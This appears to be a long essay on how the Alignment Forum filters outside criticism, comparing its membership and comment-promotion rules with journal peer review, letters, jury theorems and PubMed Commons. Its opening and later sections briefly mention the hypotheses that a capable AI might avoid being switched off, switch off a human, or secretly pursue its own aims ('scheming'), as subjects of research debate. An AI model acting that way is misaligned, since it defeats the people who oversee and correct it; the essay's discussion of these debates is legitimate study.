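Two of them concern instrumental convergence, the claim that almost any goal gives a capable agent reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off. In 2019 Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, shared an opinion piece on why people should not fear the Terminator, and then discussed the claim in a Facebook thread with Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and others. Russell answered with a simple decision problem in which a machine's best move was to switch off a human, although nobody had given it a desire for power. LeCun has generally expected obvious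 safeguards to prevent such behaviour, and worries more about misuse.

Ben Pace of the LessWrong team copied the thread to the Forum as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He praised the participants for arguing in public and offered to edit the text if anyone quoted in it asked. He directed readers from outside the field to comment on the LessWrong version. Readers who worked on relevant subjects could sign up for the Forum, and he said confirming their membership would take a day or so. A year later, Hase applied twice and got no reply.

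Commenters on the Forum took LeCun's side seriously. One saw a deep divide between researchers who want a theory in advance and those who prefer to deal with problems as they arise, and expected people on each side to have strong opinions based on what had worked for them elsewhere. Russell therefore needed to show why this problem required a theory, rather than rely on his own preference. Someone also moved a comment off the Forum, leaving it visible only on LessWrong.

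Alex Turner later assessed the thread in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*. He often agreed with Russell and Bengio, but thought LeCun and Zador sometimes made good points. He considered the debate historically important but not very illuminating. He didn't think people had significantly changed their minds, and he warned that reading it might disorient a newcomer. LeCun's arguments appeared on the Forum and were answered there only because someone who worked on the site had copied them over.

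The philosopher David Thorstad has criticized the same claim in academic work. He argues that the case for expecting AI to seek power needs a strong version of instrumental convergence, and that none of the leading defences establishes it. Thorstad also writes a blog, but *Disciplined iconoclasm*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, describes him as seeing merit in academic publishing and warning against relying too much on blogs and forums. A critic with these views may not want to join the Alignment Forum.

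Insiders have criticized the basic arguments too. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) set out the usual case for existential risk ("x-risk") from AI step by step and listed the gaps she saw in it. The first step was that superhuman AI systems would probably be goal-directed. The usual reasons for believing this include the economic value of goal-directed behaviour and the possibility that training produces it by accident.

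Grace published her list on the website of AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, and it also appeared on the Forum. It is unclear whether she posted it there as a member or somebody promoted it. Seven weeks after the original, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) replied point by point on the Forum in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* and identified the questions that the disagreement depended on. A reader who had often sent people to Grace's article later called it one of the clearest and most comprehensive resources of its kind.

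In 2023, the alignment researcher Quintin Pope published a long list of objections to an interview with Yudkowsky. Another writer on the Effective Altruism Forum wanted to answer that community's arguments in the same way, and asked which article made the best case for a substantial risk of catastrophe.

In the same year, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell and LeCun debated Max Tegmark and Bengio in public, arguing that AI research does not pose an existential threat. Steven Byrnes, who publishes on the Alignment Forum, responded on the Effective Altruism Forum with five ways he thought the two sides had talked past each other. He then described what Mitchell and LeCun seemed to believe and how he might try to change their minds. He hadn't wanted to write a post about why all their arguments were wrong, but admitted that the second half was a bit like that.

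The other three criticisms are about how the field does its research. Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat and colleagues (2024) studied the community's methods and influence in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. A reader posted the paper's abstract and introduction on LessWrong, where the post got three comments, none of which discussed the argument. One commenter found the introduction hard to read and couldn't work out its main point. The reader who had posted it explained that it wasn't their paper. The third comment recommended small formatting changes to make abstracts easier to read.

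Transformer also describes a 2025 paper on AI "scheming", the idea that a model might secretly pursue its own aims. The researchers compared work on scheming with ape-language studies from some fifty years earlier, which they thought had suffered from confirmation bias and insularity. They pointed out that a small, overlapping set of authors had written most of the papers claiming to find scheming. These authors belonged to a close community that already thought human-level AI might arrive soon, so they might over-interpret what they saw. The critics took the risk seriously and wanted more rigorous research on it.

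The most recent case comes from *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), by Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University. Navaie looked at ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, a third-party audit or an outside attempt to break its central claim, though nine discussed their own limitations. Navaie scored all ten alone, and with so small a sample, the true share of papers citing such outside checks could be as high as 28%.

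| Criticism | First published | On the Forum? | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun, 2019 | Facebook | Yes: Pace copied the debate | A discussion on the Forum and Turner's review |
| Grace, 2022 | AI Impacts | Yes: by membership or promotion | Jenner and Treutlein, on the Forum |
| Pope, 2023 | LessWrong | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| Mitchell, 2023 | Public debate | Not confirmed | Byrnes, on the Effective Altruism Forum |
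| Thorstad | Academic work | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| Ahmed and colleagues, 2024 | Journal | Not confirmed: a reader posted part of it on LessWrong | Three comments, none about the argument |
| The scheming paper, 2025 | Research paper | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| Navaie, 2026 | Research paper | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |

Only two of the eight works are confirmed to have appeared on the Forum. The other six do not count as exclusions, because members may have posted or discussed some of them there, and their authors may never have tried to get them onto the site.

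Still, the two confirmed cases suggest that community membership or fame helps a critic. Grace was already part of the community, and LeCun was one of the best-known AI researchers in the world. Both rejected some of the field's basic arguments and got serious replies, so members evidently don't shut people out just for doubting AI risk. Comparable replies to the social scientists are harder to find. If the gate does narrow the set of critics, this suggests that their reputation and kind of work matter more than their conclusions, though eight hand-picked cases can't establish that.

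### What Ahmed and colleagues found

Ahmed and colleagues argue that several overlapping communities have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Its members draw on effective altruism, the study of existential risk, and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future. Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, described this work while it was in progress, along with a related project on how alignment researchers work.

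The study covers four community activities: career advice and web forums, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. Its central claim is that building the community and producing its research reinforce each other. The introduction describes a hypothetical computer science student who joins a reading group, finds the online forums, takes a job building language models and spends evenings reading safety papers posted to those forums. The student has learned what counts as an important problem from the same people who will later judge their work.

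In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Hendrix (2024) interviewed Ahmed about the study. Ahmed had noticed the community at academic and industry events during her doctorate, when it was tightly clustered but not yet mainstream. She became more interested in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried started funding it. Some computer science professors received money to take a term off teaching and treated it as an ordinary grant, without looking into the ideas behind it. Ahmed also met people in effective altruism clothing who told her they liked the community but didn't agree with all its ideas.

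These stories are some evidence against a closed circle, because the community was recruiting many new people, including some who disagreed with it. But a group can recruit widely and still pay little attention to outside critics. Ahmed told Hendrix that the community was facing more criticism but "no accountability". On the Forum, such critics would be visible but get no answer.

Navaie reads the study as evidence of heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and of a risk that everyone ends up thinking alike. He also cites a writer named Williams, who fears that deference to high-status people and pressure to write in the accepted style will suppress ideas that challenge the field's assumptions.

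This fits the idea that familiar critics have an advantage, but it isn't evidence about the gate itself. Ahmed and colleagues studied a community much larger than the Forum and did not compare the comments that members promoted with those they left on LessWrong. The same habits could develop on a site that let everyone comment.

### Longino and tempered equality

The philosopher of science Helen Longino offers a way to tell fair filtering from unfair filtering. In *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002), she argued that scientific claims become reliable partly by surviving criticism from different points of view. This requires a scientific community to have recognized places for criticism and public standards that critics can appeal to, and to change its views over time in response to criticism. The community must also give people "tempered equality" of intellectual authority, which means that a person's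 social position or wealth shouldn't decide whether others take their arguments seriously, but the community can consider differences in knowledge.

By this standard, an administrator can reject the statistician's comment because she has misread the experiment, but not because nobody on the team has heard of her. Promoting individual comments fits the standard fairly well, since a member can judge an objection without knowing who wrote it. Admitting people because a moderator recognizes their name, or because they attended a certain event, fits it less well. A familiar name may reflect real knowledge, but it also reflects social connections.

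The norm is hardest to follow when the person deciding doesn't know the critic's field, because they can't easily tell an ignorant comment from an expert one and may have to rely on reputation. Habryka was in this position because he was uncertain about interpretability. He said the team would probably look for references and ask other people in the field whether they had found Hase's work valuable. That is a reasonable way to find out what an applicant knows, as long as the people asked are not all from the same circle.

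Longino was writing about scientific communities, so one website doesn't have to meet her standard alone, as long as the researchers who use it hear from good critics elsewhere.

### Who else can supply the missing criticism?

Members disagree sharply, so they may already make many of the objections that an outsider would raise. *AN #80*, an issue of Rohin Shah's Alignment Newsletter, reports that Paul Christiano found the current case for AI risk not very compelling and thought better arguments would get more people to take it seriously. He was also more hopeful than MIRI, which thought it was probably impossible to align human-level AI built with roughly existing methods. The Forum's recommended introductory reading includes work by both Christiano and MIRI researchers. An outsider who says only that the arguments for AI risk have gaps is therefore repeating prominent insiders.

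Insiders are less likely to raise an objection that depends on knowledge none of them has. For example, someone had to know what went wrong in the ape-language studies to compare scheming research with them.

A gated site could deal with this by choosing its gatekeepers from a wider range of people. Similarly, one commenter suggested that the LessWrong team ask some "optimists" to help choose the posts it features. The commenter also thought a fairly small group of people who reason well could be enough, and gave the Alignment Forum at its launch as an example. On this view, a small membership is acceptable if the members are well chosen.

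Members can also bring in criticism from elsewhere, as Pace did with the Facebook debate. This works well for people like LeCun, whose arguments members will come across anyway. It works less well for the statistician, because a member has to find her comment and see its value before bringing it in, and members may have already failed to see its value when she posted it on LessWrong. Critics whose work is brought in this way may also be absent from the discussion. When readers complained about Ahmed and colleagues' introduction, the person who had posted it could only thank them and apologize for the confusion.

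Outsiders can also publish elsewhere, and some people in the effective altruism community would prefer more criticism to go through journals. *Against EA Community Received Wisdom* defends peer review as the method that nearly every academic discipline has adopted and that governments choose when they can, and it rejects comments and upvotes on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum as a substitute. Hase said it had been easier to get a safety paper into an AI conference and discuss it with researchers there than to get his post onto the Forum.

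Critics can have trouble publishing elsewhere too. Ahmed and colleagues' study appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* on power in AI. The issue's editors, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, told Hendrix that they had collected papers on this subject that were struggling to get published. A conference had rejected one of Burrell's own. Metcalf said earlier reviewers had often objected that the papers named power too directly or seemed too negative about the community. The editors asked the authors for this feedback, and the contributors then reviewed each other's work in a process that Metcalf called supportive. This got the papers published, but people who shared many of the same concerns were judging one another, much as the Forum's members do.

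Publishing criticism elsewhere doesn't help much if the people being criticized don't read it. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, has asked safety researchers outside universities why they don't publish in the usual machine-learning venues. According to Transformer, one common reply was that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them. Academics have also kept their distance. Krueger said that until quite recently most of them had dismissed alignment as "very fringe", and he warned LessWrong's users that some established researchers thought them badly overconfident. Many of the people best placed to criticize the Forum's research may never have tried to comment there, and a more generous promotion policy wouldn't reach them.

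## How journals decide who may criticize

Academics who have never used the Alignment Forum will probably compare its rules on who may post and criticize with those of journals and conferences. A journal has one procedure for research articles, which critics can use like anyone else, and a separate, narrower one for short replies to articles it has published.

### From submission to decision

Anyone can submit an article to a journal without applying for membership or knowing anybody. An editor reads the manuscript first and may turn it down without consulting reviewers, which academics call desk rejection. Leading journals do this often. *Nature*, for example, accepts between 8% and 12% of submissions, depending on the year, and declines many of the others without review.

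If the editor thinks the article has a chance, they look for reviewers. In *Is Peer Review a Good Idea?*, Heesen and Bright (2021) describe the usual arrangement, in which one to three researchers who know the subject each send the editor a report, a verdict or both. The authors usually don't learn who the reviewers are, and some journals also hide the authors' identities from the reviewers. The reviewers only advise the editor, who decides whether to accept the article, reject it or ask for changes.

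An author who thinks a rejection was a mistake can appeal to the editor, who may well have made the decision, or try another journal, as most seem to do. *The Validity of Peer Review in a General Medicine Journal* followed 331 articles that the *Journal of General Internal Medicine* rejected. Of these, 243 (73%) eventually appeared in 84 other journals, on average 8.8 months later than the articles the first journal had accepted.

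Suppose the statistician finds that a well-known article misuses a test. She can write this up as an article and submit it like anyone else. But editors and reviewers also consider an article's likely impact, and a manuscript that only corrects one mistake may not seem important enough. She might have to build a larger study around her objection to get it published this way, so for a short objection she needs the other procedure.

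### Criticizing an article after it appears

*Post-publication critique at top-ranked journals across scientific disciplines* (Hardwicke, Thibault and colleagues, 2022) examined the rules for such replies at 330 journals, the 15 with the highest impact factors in each of 22 disciplines. A journal's impact factor measures how often other researchers cite its recent articles. Two people independently read each journal's instructions to authors, then settled any differences.

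They found that 207 of the 330 journals, or 63%, accepted criticism of their own articles in some form. All 15 journals in clinical medicine did, but only 7 of the 15 in computer science and 2 of the 15 in mathematics, the two fields closest to much of the work on the Forum. Computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences, which the journal figures don't cover.

A letter is the most common form. Commentaries are longer and more like articles, while a web comment appears on the article's own page. The limits here are medians for the journals that gave a number:

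| Form of criticism | Journals offering it | Word limit | Deadline after publication | Outside reviewers, at least sometimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 118 | 500 | 8 weeks | 20% |
| Commentary | 85 | 1,200 | 26 weeks | 55% |
| Web comment | 41 | 600 | No journal gave a number | None |

Some journals are much stricter. The *New England Journal of Medicine* gave letter writers 175 words and three weeks, and the *Lancet* gave them 250 words and two weeks. The statistician would have to notice the misused test within days, check it, and explain the error and its importance in a paragraph or so. *Neurology* sensibly made an exception to its eight-week limit for people who report possible errors in the data or analysis.

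Hardwicke and colleagues then randomly selected ten articles from 2018 from each of the 207 journals (one journal had only six), for a total of 2,066. Only 39 of these, or 1.9%, had received a published critique. About half of the 39 were in clinical medicine, where the rate was 13%. The rate across the other 21 disciplines combined was roughly 1%.

These figures don't measure how much criticism editors rejected, because the researchers could count only what was published. Perhaps few people wrote in. A tight word limit and a short deadline would discourage some people, and a letter does little for an academic's career.

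The authors answered 44 of the 58 critiques, or about three in four. In 41 of those replies, they said their original conclusions were unchanged. Some of these authors were no doubt right, but it is hard to believe that nearly all were.

The journal may also look bad if the critic is right, because it accepted the article. Hardwicke said in Times Higher Education's *World's top journals 'limiting critiques'* that journals have an inherent conflict of interest in these cases. He wanted a journal to try appointing an independent editor to handle criticism, corrections and retractions.

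LessWrong is less restrictive. The statistician can comment at any time and at any length under LessWrong's copy of any Forum article, and the Forum's reviewers will consider what she writes. Only the 41 journals with web comments offered anything similar, and some of those set limits. The *Journal of the American Medical Association*, for instance, allowed 600 words and warned that it might reject comments submitted long after the article was published.

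### The argument over the right comparison

In the 2021 thread about membership, Habryka and Hase argued over whether the Forum was more or less open than academia. Habryka thought commenting on an article was "close to impossible" in a journal and much easier through LessWrong. Academics talk to each other at conferences, but he thought someone outside academia would find it much harder to attend one and make connections there than to open a LessWrong account. He also thought alignment researchers held far more of their discussions in public than almost any academic field, and he asked which other field had a forum like this without very high standards for members.

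Hardwicke and colleagues, writing a year later, largely bear Habryka out on comments, though "close to impossible" is too strong for medicine.

Hase's definition of a closed discussion was about who could take part at all. By that definition, no academic discussion is closed, because anyone can in theory get a paper accepted, go to the meeting and talk to people. He had found no such way into the Forum.

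In theory, anyone can submit a paper to a conference, but a person with no institution and no training in academic writing probably won't get it accepted or be able to pay for the trip. Hase had already overcome these obstacles, as Habryka pointed out that computer scientists in general have. Still, Hase had a point about recourse. People who submit to a journal know that they have submitted something and that an editor owes them a decision. Nobody writing on LessWrong could count on that before the review queue.

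Rohin Shah proposed that everyone stop using the word "closed" and ask separately who could read a discussion and who could write in it. He had always thought the Forum made alignment research much easier for the public to read than academic work. The thread convinced him that the Forum was also more open than academia to outside writers, but he still didn't expect academics to see it that way.

Shah could think of two arguments to give them. One was that the Forum is more like the conversations researchers have at a conference, which are usually private, than like a journal. The other was that academic publishing is less open than it looks, because authors have to follow a field's unwritten norms, many of which have little to do with quality. He doubted that either would persuade anyone. People who rarely read the Forum wouldn't think of it as a conversation, and the article that started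 the dispute, Hase's review of interpretability papers, was close to something a journal could publish. Few academics would accept the point about norms.

Shah's distinction settles most of the dispute. Hase's comparison fits better for someone with a full article, who could submit it directly to a journal and wait for an answer. Habryka's fits better for someone who objects to another person's article, which is the case that matters for criticism. The review queue, which came out of the same thread, has since given non-members a recognizable way to submit comments.

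#### Is a member an author, a reviewer or an editor?

Habryka compared members to journal editors and conference committees. He said those positions were harder to get than membership, and that the process for getting them was more opaque.

A member has more power than a journal's author, who can't publish anything until someone else agrees. A member's role is also quite different from a reviewer's. Reviewers write opinions of an article for an editor to act on, whereas a member can promote a comment alone, without giving a reason.

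A member's role is closest to that of a journal editor, because both decide which of other people's work will appear. But an editor has to deal with every submission, and would normally hand their own manuscript to a colleague. A member can ignore every outsider's comment and publish their own articles as soon as they finish them. The administrators who run the queue are more like editors, since they have promised to decide on everything in it.

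Habryka's comparison therefore applies to the power to promote, which journals also give to few people through an opaque process, but not to commenting, because people don't have to be a journal's editors to criticize its papers.

The procedures compare like this:

| | Research article in a journal | Reply to a journal's article | Non-member's comment on the Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may submit | Anyone | Anyone, if the journal takes replies | Anyone with an account |
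| Who decides | An editor, often with advice from one to three reviewers | An editor, sometimes with outside reviewers | An administrator, or any member who chooses to promote it |
| Anonymity | Some journals hide authors' names from reviewers | Varies | Name or pseudonym visible to everyone |
| Reasons | Reviewers' reports, but often very little after a desk rejection | Varies | At least one sentence if the queue's reviewers refuse it, nothing if nobody notices it on LessWrong |
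| Time taken | Often months | Varies, and the critic may have only weeks to write | Three days promised in the queue |
| Appeal | To the editor | To the editor | To the LessWrong team, informally |
| Conflicts of interest | Many journals ask editors and reviewers to declare them | The journal judges criticism of its own article | No published rule |
| After a refusal | The author can try another journal | The critic can publish elsewhere, away from the article | The comment stays on LessWrong, under a copy of the article |

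The Forum's biggest advantage for critics is in the last row. It is weakest on appeals and conflicts of interest, though journal appeals are not very independent either.

### How well do journals choose?

If academic gatekeeping worked very well, the Forum's team might do best to copy it. Most of the evidence on how well it works concerns whole articles, not criticism, and usually measures quality by citations.

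*Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping* (Siler, Lee and Bero, 2014) followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted in 2003 and 2004 to three leading medical journals, *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *Lancet* and the *BMJ*. The journals published 62 of them and rejected 946, including more than 700 that editors rejected without sending them to peer reviewers. Of the 946, 757 later appeared elsewhere, and the other 189 either changed beyond recognition or disappeared.

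On average, the editors and reviewers chose sensibly. Among articles that were eventually published, those that reviewers had scored poorly drew fewer citations, and those rejected without review drew fewer than those rejected after it. But the three journals had rejected the 14 most-cited articles in the group, 12 of them without review. Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn’t imply lack of article importance* (2014) also highlighted the finding that some rejected papers drew more citations than any paper the journals had accepted.

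The journals accepted so few manuscripts that chance alone could explain why they missed all 14. If they had picked their 62 at random from the 819 that were eventually published somewhere, they would have missed all 14 about one time in three. The result suggests that editors had no special talent for spotting brilliant work, even though they could tell ordinary papers from weak ones, but it doesn't show that they are prejudiced against it.

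Citations are an imperfect test, since people cite an article partly because it appeared in a famous journal. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* partly corrects for this by comparing each rejected paper with other papers in the journal that later published it. The rejected papers received only about 40% as many citations as the median paper there, so the editors who rejected them had, on average, picked out papers that would be cited less.

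*Assessing peer review by gauging the fate of rejected manuscripts*, a smaller study, found a similar result at a journal of social simulation. The journal's own articles averaged 34.4 citations, while manuscripts that it rejected and another journal published averaged 13.7.

#### The same paper, two committees

Citations take years to accumulate, so a quicker test is to give the same paper to two sets of reviewers and see whether they agree. NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, did this in 2014 by sending each of 166 submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on the accept or reject decision for 43 of them (26%).

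That disagreement is larger than it may sound, because the conference rejected most submissions and the committees could agree on many papers just by both saying no. If each committee had accepted 22.5% of the papers at random, which is about the real rate, they would have disagreed on 35% of them (2 × 0.225 × 0.775). They actually disagreed less than that, but not by much. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

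The organizers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, and the committees disagreed on 23%. Again, the other committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. It is encouraging that decisions hadn't become less consistent even though NeurIPS was much larger, but acceptance of a borderline paper still depended partly on luck.

Nobody appears to have published a similar test of the Forum's administrators or of journal editors handling letters. If trained reviewers who spend hours on a paper disagree this often, one administrator who reads a comment in a few minutes is unlikely to be much more reliable.

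#### The author's name

Huber and colleagues (2022) tested how much a reviewer's opinion depends on who wrote the paper. They invited more than 3,300 researchers to review a finance paper by a Nobel laureate and a little-known junior researcher. Some reviewers saw only the laureate's name, some only the junior researcher's, and some neither. Of those who saw the laureate's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw the junior researcher's. People were also more willing to review the paper if they thought the laureate had written it.

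This was a single paper in a single field, so the effect may be smaller elsewhere. But the effect is large, and it matters for critics because the Forum doesn't hide names. Administrators and members can see who wrote a comment and how LessWrong's readers have voted on it. Many LessWrong users write under pseudonyms, which hide their jobs and degrees, but a pseudonym soon gets a reputation of its own, so a critic with a new one is in a similar position to the junior author.

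A journal can easily hide names because its reviewers read the manuscript before anyone else does. The Forum can't fully hide them while every submission immediately appears on LessWrong under the writer's name. It could at least show administrators a submitted comment without its author or score, and ask for a first opinion before revealing either.

### Publishing first and reviewing later

Heesen and Bright want to abolish peer review before publication. Authors would put their articles on an online archive whenever they thought them ready, as many mathematicians and physicists already do, and would revise them in response to comments. Journals would then pick the best of these articles, with the help of reviewers if they liked.

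They judge the idea only by whether it would help scientists produce knowledge efficiently. They claim that each likely effect is either good, neutral or impossible to judge on the present evidence. If that is right, nobody has to decide how much each effect matters, because none of the known ones favours the current system.

One benefit is that researchers could build on a result at once instead of waiting months for reviewers. They could also choose what to review, whereas an editor may now assign the work to whoever is least able to refuse. Careers would also depend less on a few editors. Heesen and Bright distinguish the immediate credit for publishing in a famous journal from the credit that builds up over years through citations and prizes. The first depends on an editor and up to three reviewers, while the second comes from the whole field. They think the second is the better guide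 to how valuable the work is.

Heesen and Bright argue that reviewers don't reliably sort good work from bad, in reply to the objection that readers need someone to do this. At one leading medical journal, reviewers agreed with each other barely more often than they would have by chance. High-ranking journals also retract more articles and exaggerate effects more than lower-ranking ones. Reviewers also catch little fraud, because they read the paper but don't repeat the experiment.

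Their case on sorting is weaker than they suggest. They say long-run citations measure a paper's worth better than an early verdict does, and by that measure the journals did sort papers. Papers that reviewers disliked got fewer citations in the medical study, and rejected papers got fewer than others in the same journal. Individual reviewers can be very inconsistent and still be right a little more often than wrong. The evidence suggests that journals sort badly for the time and money they take, which is reason enough to consider changing them.

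*Peer review may not be such a bad idea*, a published reply to Heesen and Bright, objects that they ignored the burden of changing the system and some ways that review before publication can avoid bias. Huber and colleagues' results partly support the second objection, because reviewers might take an anonymous manuscript more seriously than the same manuscript with an unknown name on it.

LessWrong and the Forum already work much as Heesen and Bright propose, with publication first and selection afterwards. Habryka's advice to treat promotion as a bonus is close to their remark that a journal publication can work like a prize. Their proposal is only about selecting articles, whereas the Forum also selects replies.

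#### Who would read the unknowns?

Heesen and Bright are less confident about two consequences, one of which affects non-experts. Journalists, officials and other non-experts now take peer review as a sign that at least one expert found the work respectable, and nobody knows what they would use instead. Heesen and Bright suggest that they could use publication in one of the new selective journals, which would be a stronger sign because the field would have had time to react to the work.

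Their other worry is about unknown authors. Famous people often get more credit than others for the same work, which sociologists call the Matthew effect. If everyone posted articles online, readers might choose only authors they knew. An unknown author who submits to a journal is at least sure that an editor will look at the manuscript. Heesen and Bright point out that researchers would benefit from finding good ideas their rivals had overlooked, but they don't think this solves the problem. They suggest that someone like an editor could ask people to review new articles, so that each got a minimum number of readers. They also note that journals may favour famous authors too, in which case abolishing early review might even help.

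An unknown critic on LessWrong is in much the same position, since no one has to read the comment and people may skip a name they don't recognize. An administrator is sure to read a comment in the Forum's queue. The team could also ask a suitable member to answer a technical objection that nobody in the office can judge, much as Heesen and Bright suggest for articles. The member would have to read the objection carefully, and the critic would get a reply from someone who understood it. This would take time, but less than reviewing a paper.

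### Would a crowd judge better?

In a later paper, *Jury Theorems for Peer Review* (Arvan, Bright and Heesen 2022), the same two philosophers and a third author argue that large numbers of readers would also judge research more accurately. They start from a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If a group votes on a question that has a right answer, each person is on average more likely to be right than wrong, and their votes are independent, then a larger group is more likely to reach the right answer by majority vote.

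For example, if each person is right 60% of the time, the majority of a group of three is right when all three are right (0.6³ = 0.216) or exactly two are (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432). The total is 0.648, or about 65%. With 25 people who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 85% of the time.

The effect is much weaker when people are barely better than chance. Arvan and colleagues imagine 100 voters who are each right 51% of the time. The chance that the majority is wrong is about 38%, with another 8% chance of a tie. With 100,000 such voters, the chance of a wrong verdict falls to about one in ten billion. No paper will ever have that many reviewers, but Arvan and colleagues argue that even going from three to five should help.

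Reviewers usually give more than a yes or no, so the paper includes two further models. In the first, each reviewer gives an article a score that is right on average but varies at random. If each score has variance σ², the average of *n* independent scores has variance σ²/*n*, so adding reviewers makes the average less likely to rank a worse article above a better one. In the second, reviewers consider many features of an article, and each has their own biases about which combinations are good. If those biases point in different directions, they tend to cancel out as the number of reviewers grows.

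The argument depends on open review producing more reviews per paper. Arvan and colleagues have a good reason to expect this even if nobody does extra work. When one journal rejects a paper, the next usually starts again with new reviewers, and nobody else sees the old reports. On a public site, every review would stay available. They admit that there is little evidence of how much people would volunteer. It consists largely of cases like a physicist without an academic post whose theory of everything drew a lot of expert discussion in 2007, and a famous mathematician's claimed proof of about 500 pages, which other mathematicians checked for flaws.

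#### When the crowd knows less

A few experts could judge papers better than a large crowd if journal editors picked reviewers who were better than the crowd's members. Arvan and colleagues doubt that editors do. They cite the low agreement between reviewers, and an experiment in which researchers resubmitted 12 articles to the psychology journals that had already published them. Nine got past the editors, and reviewers rejected eight of those, often for serious faults in method. Arvan and colleagues also think that specialists who go to the same conferences are prone to the same mistakes.

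This argument is persuasive about whether a paper is good overall, but less so about a technical objection, where most readers may be more likely to be wrong than right. Condorcet's theorem then works in reverse, and adding voters makes the majority less reliable. If LessWrong's readers are each right only 40% of the time about a subtle point in statistics, a majority vote of 25 of them is right about 15% of the time, and three competent statisticians would be far more reliable.

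#### When votes count unequally

On LessWrong, people with more karma have stronger votes and everyone can see the score, so these aren't the equal, independent votes that the simple theorem assumes.

If five readers are each independently right 60% of the time about the statistician's objection, and their votes count equally, the majority is right 68% of the time. If one reader's vote is instead worth six points and the others' are worth one each, the other four can never outvote that reader, so the group is right only 60% of the time.

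Unequal votes can help if people who know more have stronger votes. If the reader with six points is right 80% of the time, letting that reader decide is better than an equal vote of all five, which gives the right answer 75% of the time. Arvan and colleagues make the same point about averaging reviewers' scores, which works better if each reviewer's weight reflects their competence. But the weights have to be based on accurate information about competence. Karma measures how much readers have liked everything a person has written on the site, which may have nothing to do with whether that person understands the test in question.

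#### When voters copy each other

Visible scores can do even more damage. Suppose 25 readers with equal votes vote in turn, and each would be right 60% of the time on their own. If 12 of the other 24 copy the first reader, those 13 votes are a majority, so the first reader decides the result and the crowd is right 60% of the time instead of 85%. If only six copy the first reader, the majority is right about 68% of the time, which is no better than five people voting independently.

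Real readers seldom behave so crudely. Arvan and colleagues note that people can influence each other without ruining the result, as long as they add some judgement of their own. They also cite studies in which researchers predicted whether experiments would replicate. Markets, where traders could see the current price, did at least as well as surveys, where respondents didn't see each other's answers. This is encouraging, but a trader can profit by betting against a price that looks wrong, whereas a LessWrong reader gains nothing by voting against a score and will find it easier to go along with the score.

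The same problem affects the decision about promotion, because administrators consider the reaction on LessWrong. An administrator who follows that reaction isn't adding an independent opinion. If the first few voters misunderstood the objection, later voters and the administrator may be repeating their mistake.

Arvan and colleagues would let anyone review anything, since restrictions would mean fewer reviewers and would shield each field's shared mistakes from criticism. To guard against trolls and organized campaigns, they suggest that each small field also have a list of more than 20 but fewer than 100 recognized experts. Readers would see the experts' average score beside everyone's. If the two were far apart, readers would know to look at the paper for themselves, because a mob might have skewed the overall score or outsiders might have noticed something the experts had missed.

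The Forum has almost exactly this arrangement, with separate scores and, at the last count, 50 to 100 members. But only LessWrong shows the two scores together, so the Forum's readers can't see the gap between them, even when it would be informative, as when outsiders admired an objection that members ignored.

A crowd helps criticism more by finding errors than by voting. Correcting an article takes only one person who finds the mistake and can explain it. If each reader has a 5% chance of spotting a particular error, the chance that at least one does is 14% with three reviewers and 72% with 25 readers. But the other readers still have to recognize that the objection is right, and if most of them can't follow it, their votes may bury it.

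## Other ways to decide who may comment on research

Other research sites have set different rules for who may comment. Only published authors could comment on PubMed Commons, while anyone can comment anonymously on PubPeer. On arXiv, where critics post whole papers, newcomers need an established author to vouch for them. A new journal for alignment research plans to pay its reviewers.

### PubMed Commons: signed comments from published authors

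In 2013, the US National Library of Medicine added a comment section called PubMed Commons to PubMed, its free index of biomedical articles. According to The Publication Plan's *PubMed Commons now discontinued* (2018), anyone who had written an article listed in PubMed could register and comment on any other listed article. Members had to sign their comments. They could also rate how useful a comment was and invite each other to join a discussion. In a blog post regretting the closure, The BMJ quoted the service's aim of encouraging "constructive criticism and high quality discussions."

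This test was much easier to pass than the Alignment Forum's, because one listed article was enough and no existing member had to be excited by it.

Even so, few people took part. By early 2018, readers had commented on only 6,000 of PubMed's 28 million articles, according to NCBI's *PubMed Commons to be Discontinued* (2018), the closure notice from the library's biotechnology centre. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the library's parent body, had noticed the low use in 2015 and extended the service in the hope that more people would join. In 2018, the NIH decided that participation was too low to justify more spending, particularly as people could comment elsewhere. The library closed the service on 5 March 2018 and archived the comments, according to NLM's *PubMed Commons Discontinued on March 5, 2018* (2018).

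One in 4,700 makes the service look a little worse than it was, because many of the 28 million articles were old and nobody had reason to discuss them. If PubMed gained a million articles a year while the comment section was open, and readers commented only on those, the rate would be about one in 670. Even at that rate, only about three of the Alignment Forum's posts up to 2021 would have had any comments, but those posts averaged more than four comments each.

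Requiring a record of past work doesn't have to leave a comment section empty. Members of the Forum share a subject, know each other's work and can expect an answer. Two people with articles in PubMed may have nothing in common, and one may never learn that the other has commented.

Readers who replied to the closure notice had other explanations. One had only just learned of PubMed Commons and blamed a lack of publicity. Mike Tatham of the University of Dundee, who had posted two comments, thought people were afraid. A scientist who criticizes a colleague's paper under their own name may find that colleague reviewing their next paper or grant application. Tatham approved of requiring names and a publication record because he thought people would take more care, but he thought NIH must have known that fewer people would comment. He despaired at how many papers in his field had flaws that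 specialists knew about but nobody had pointed out in public.

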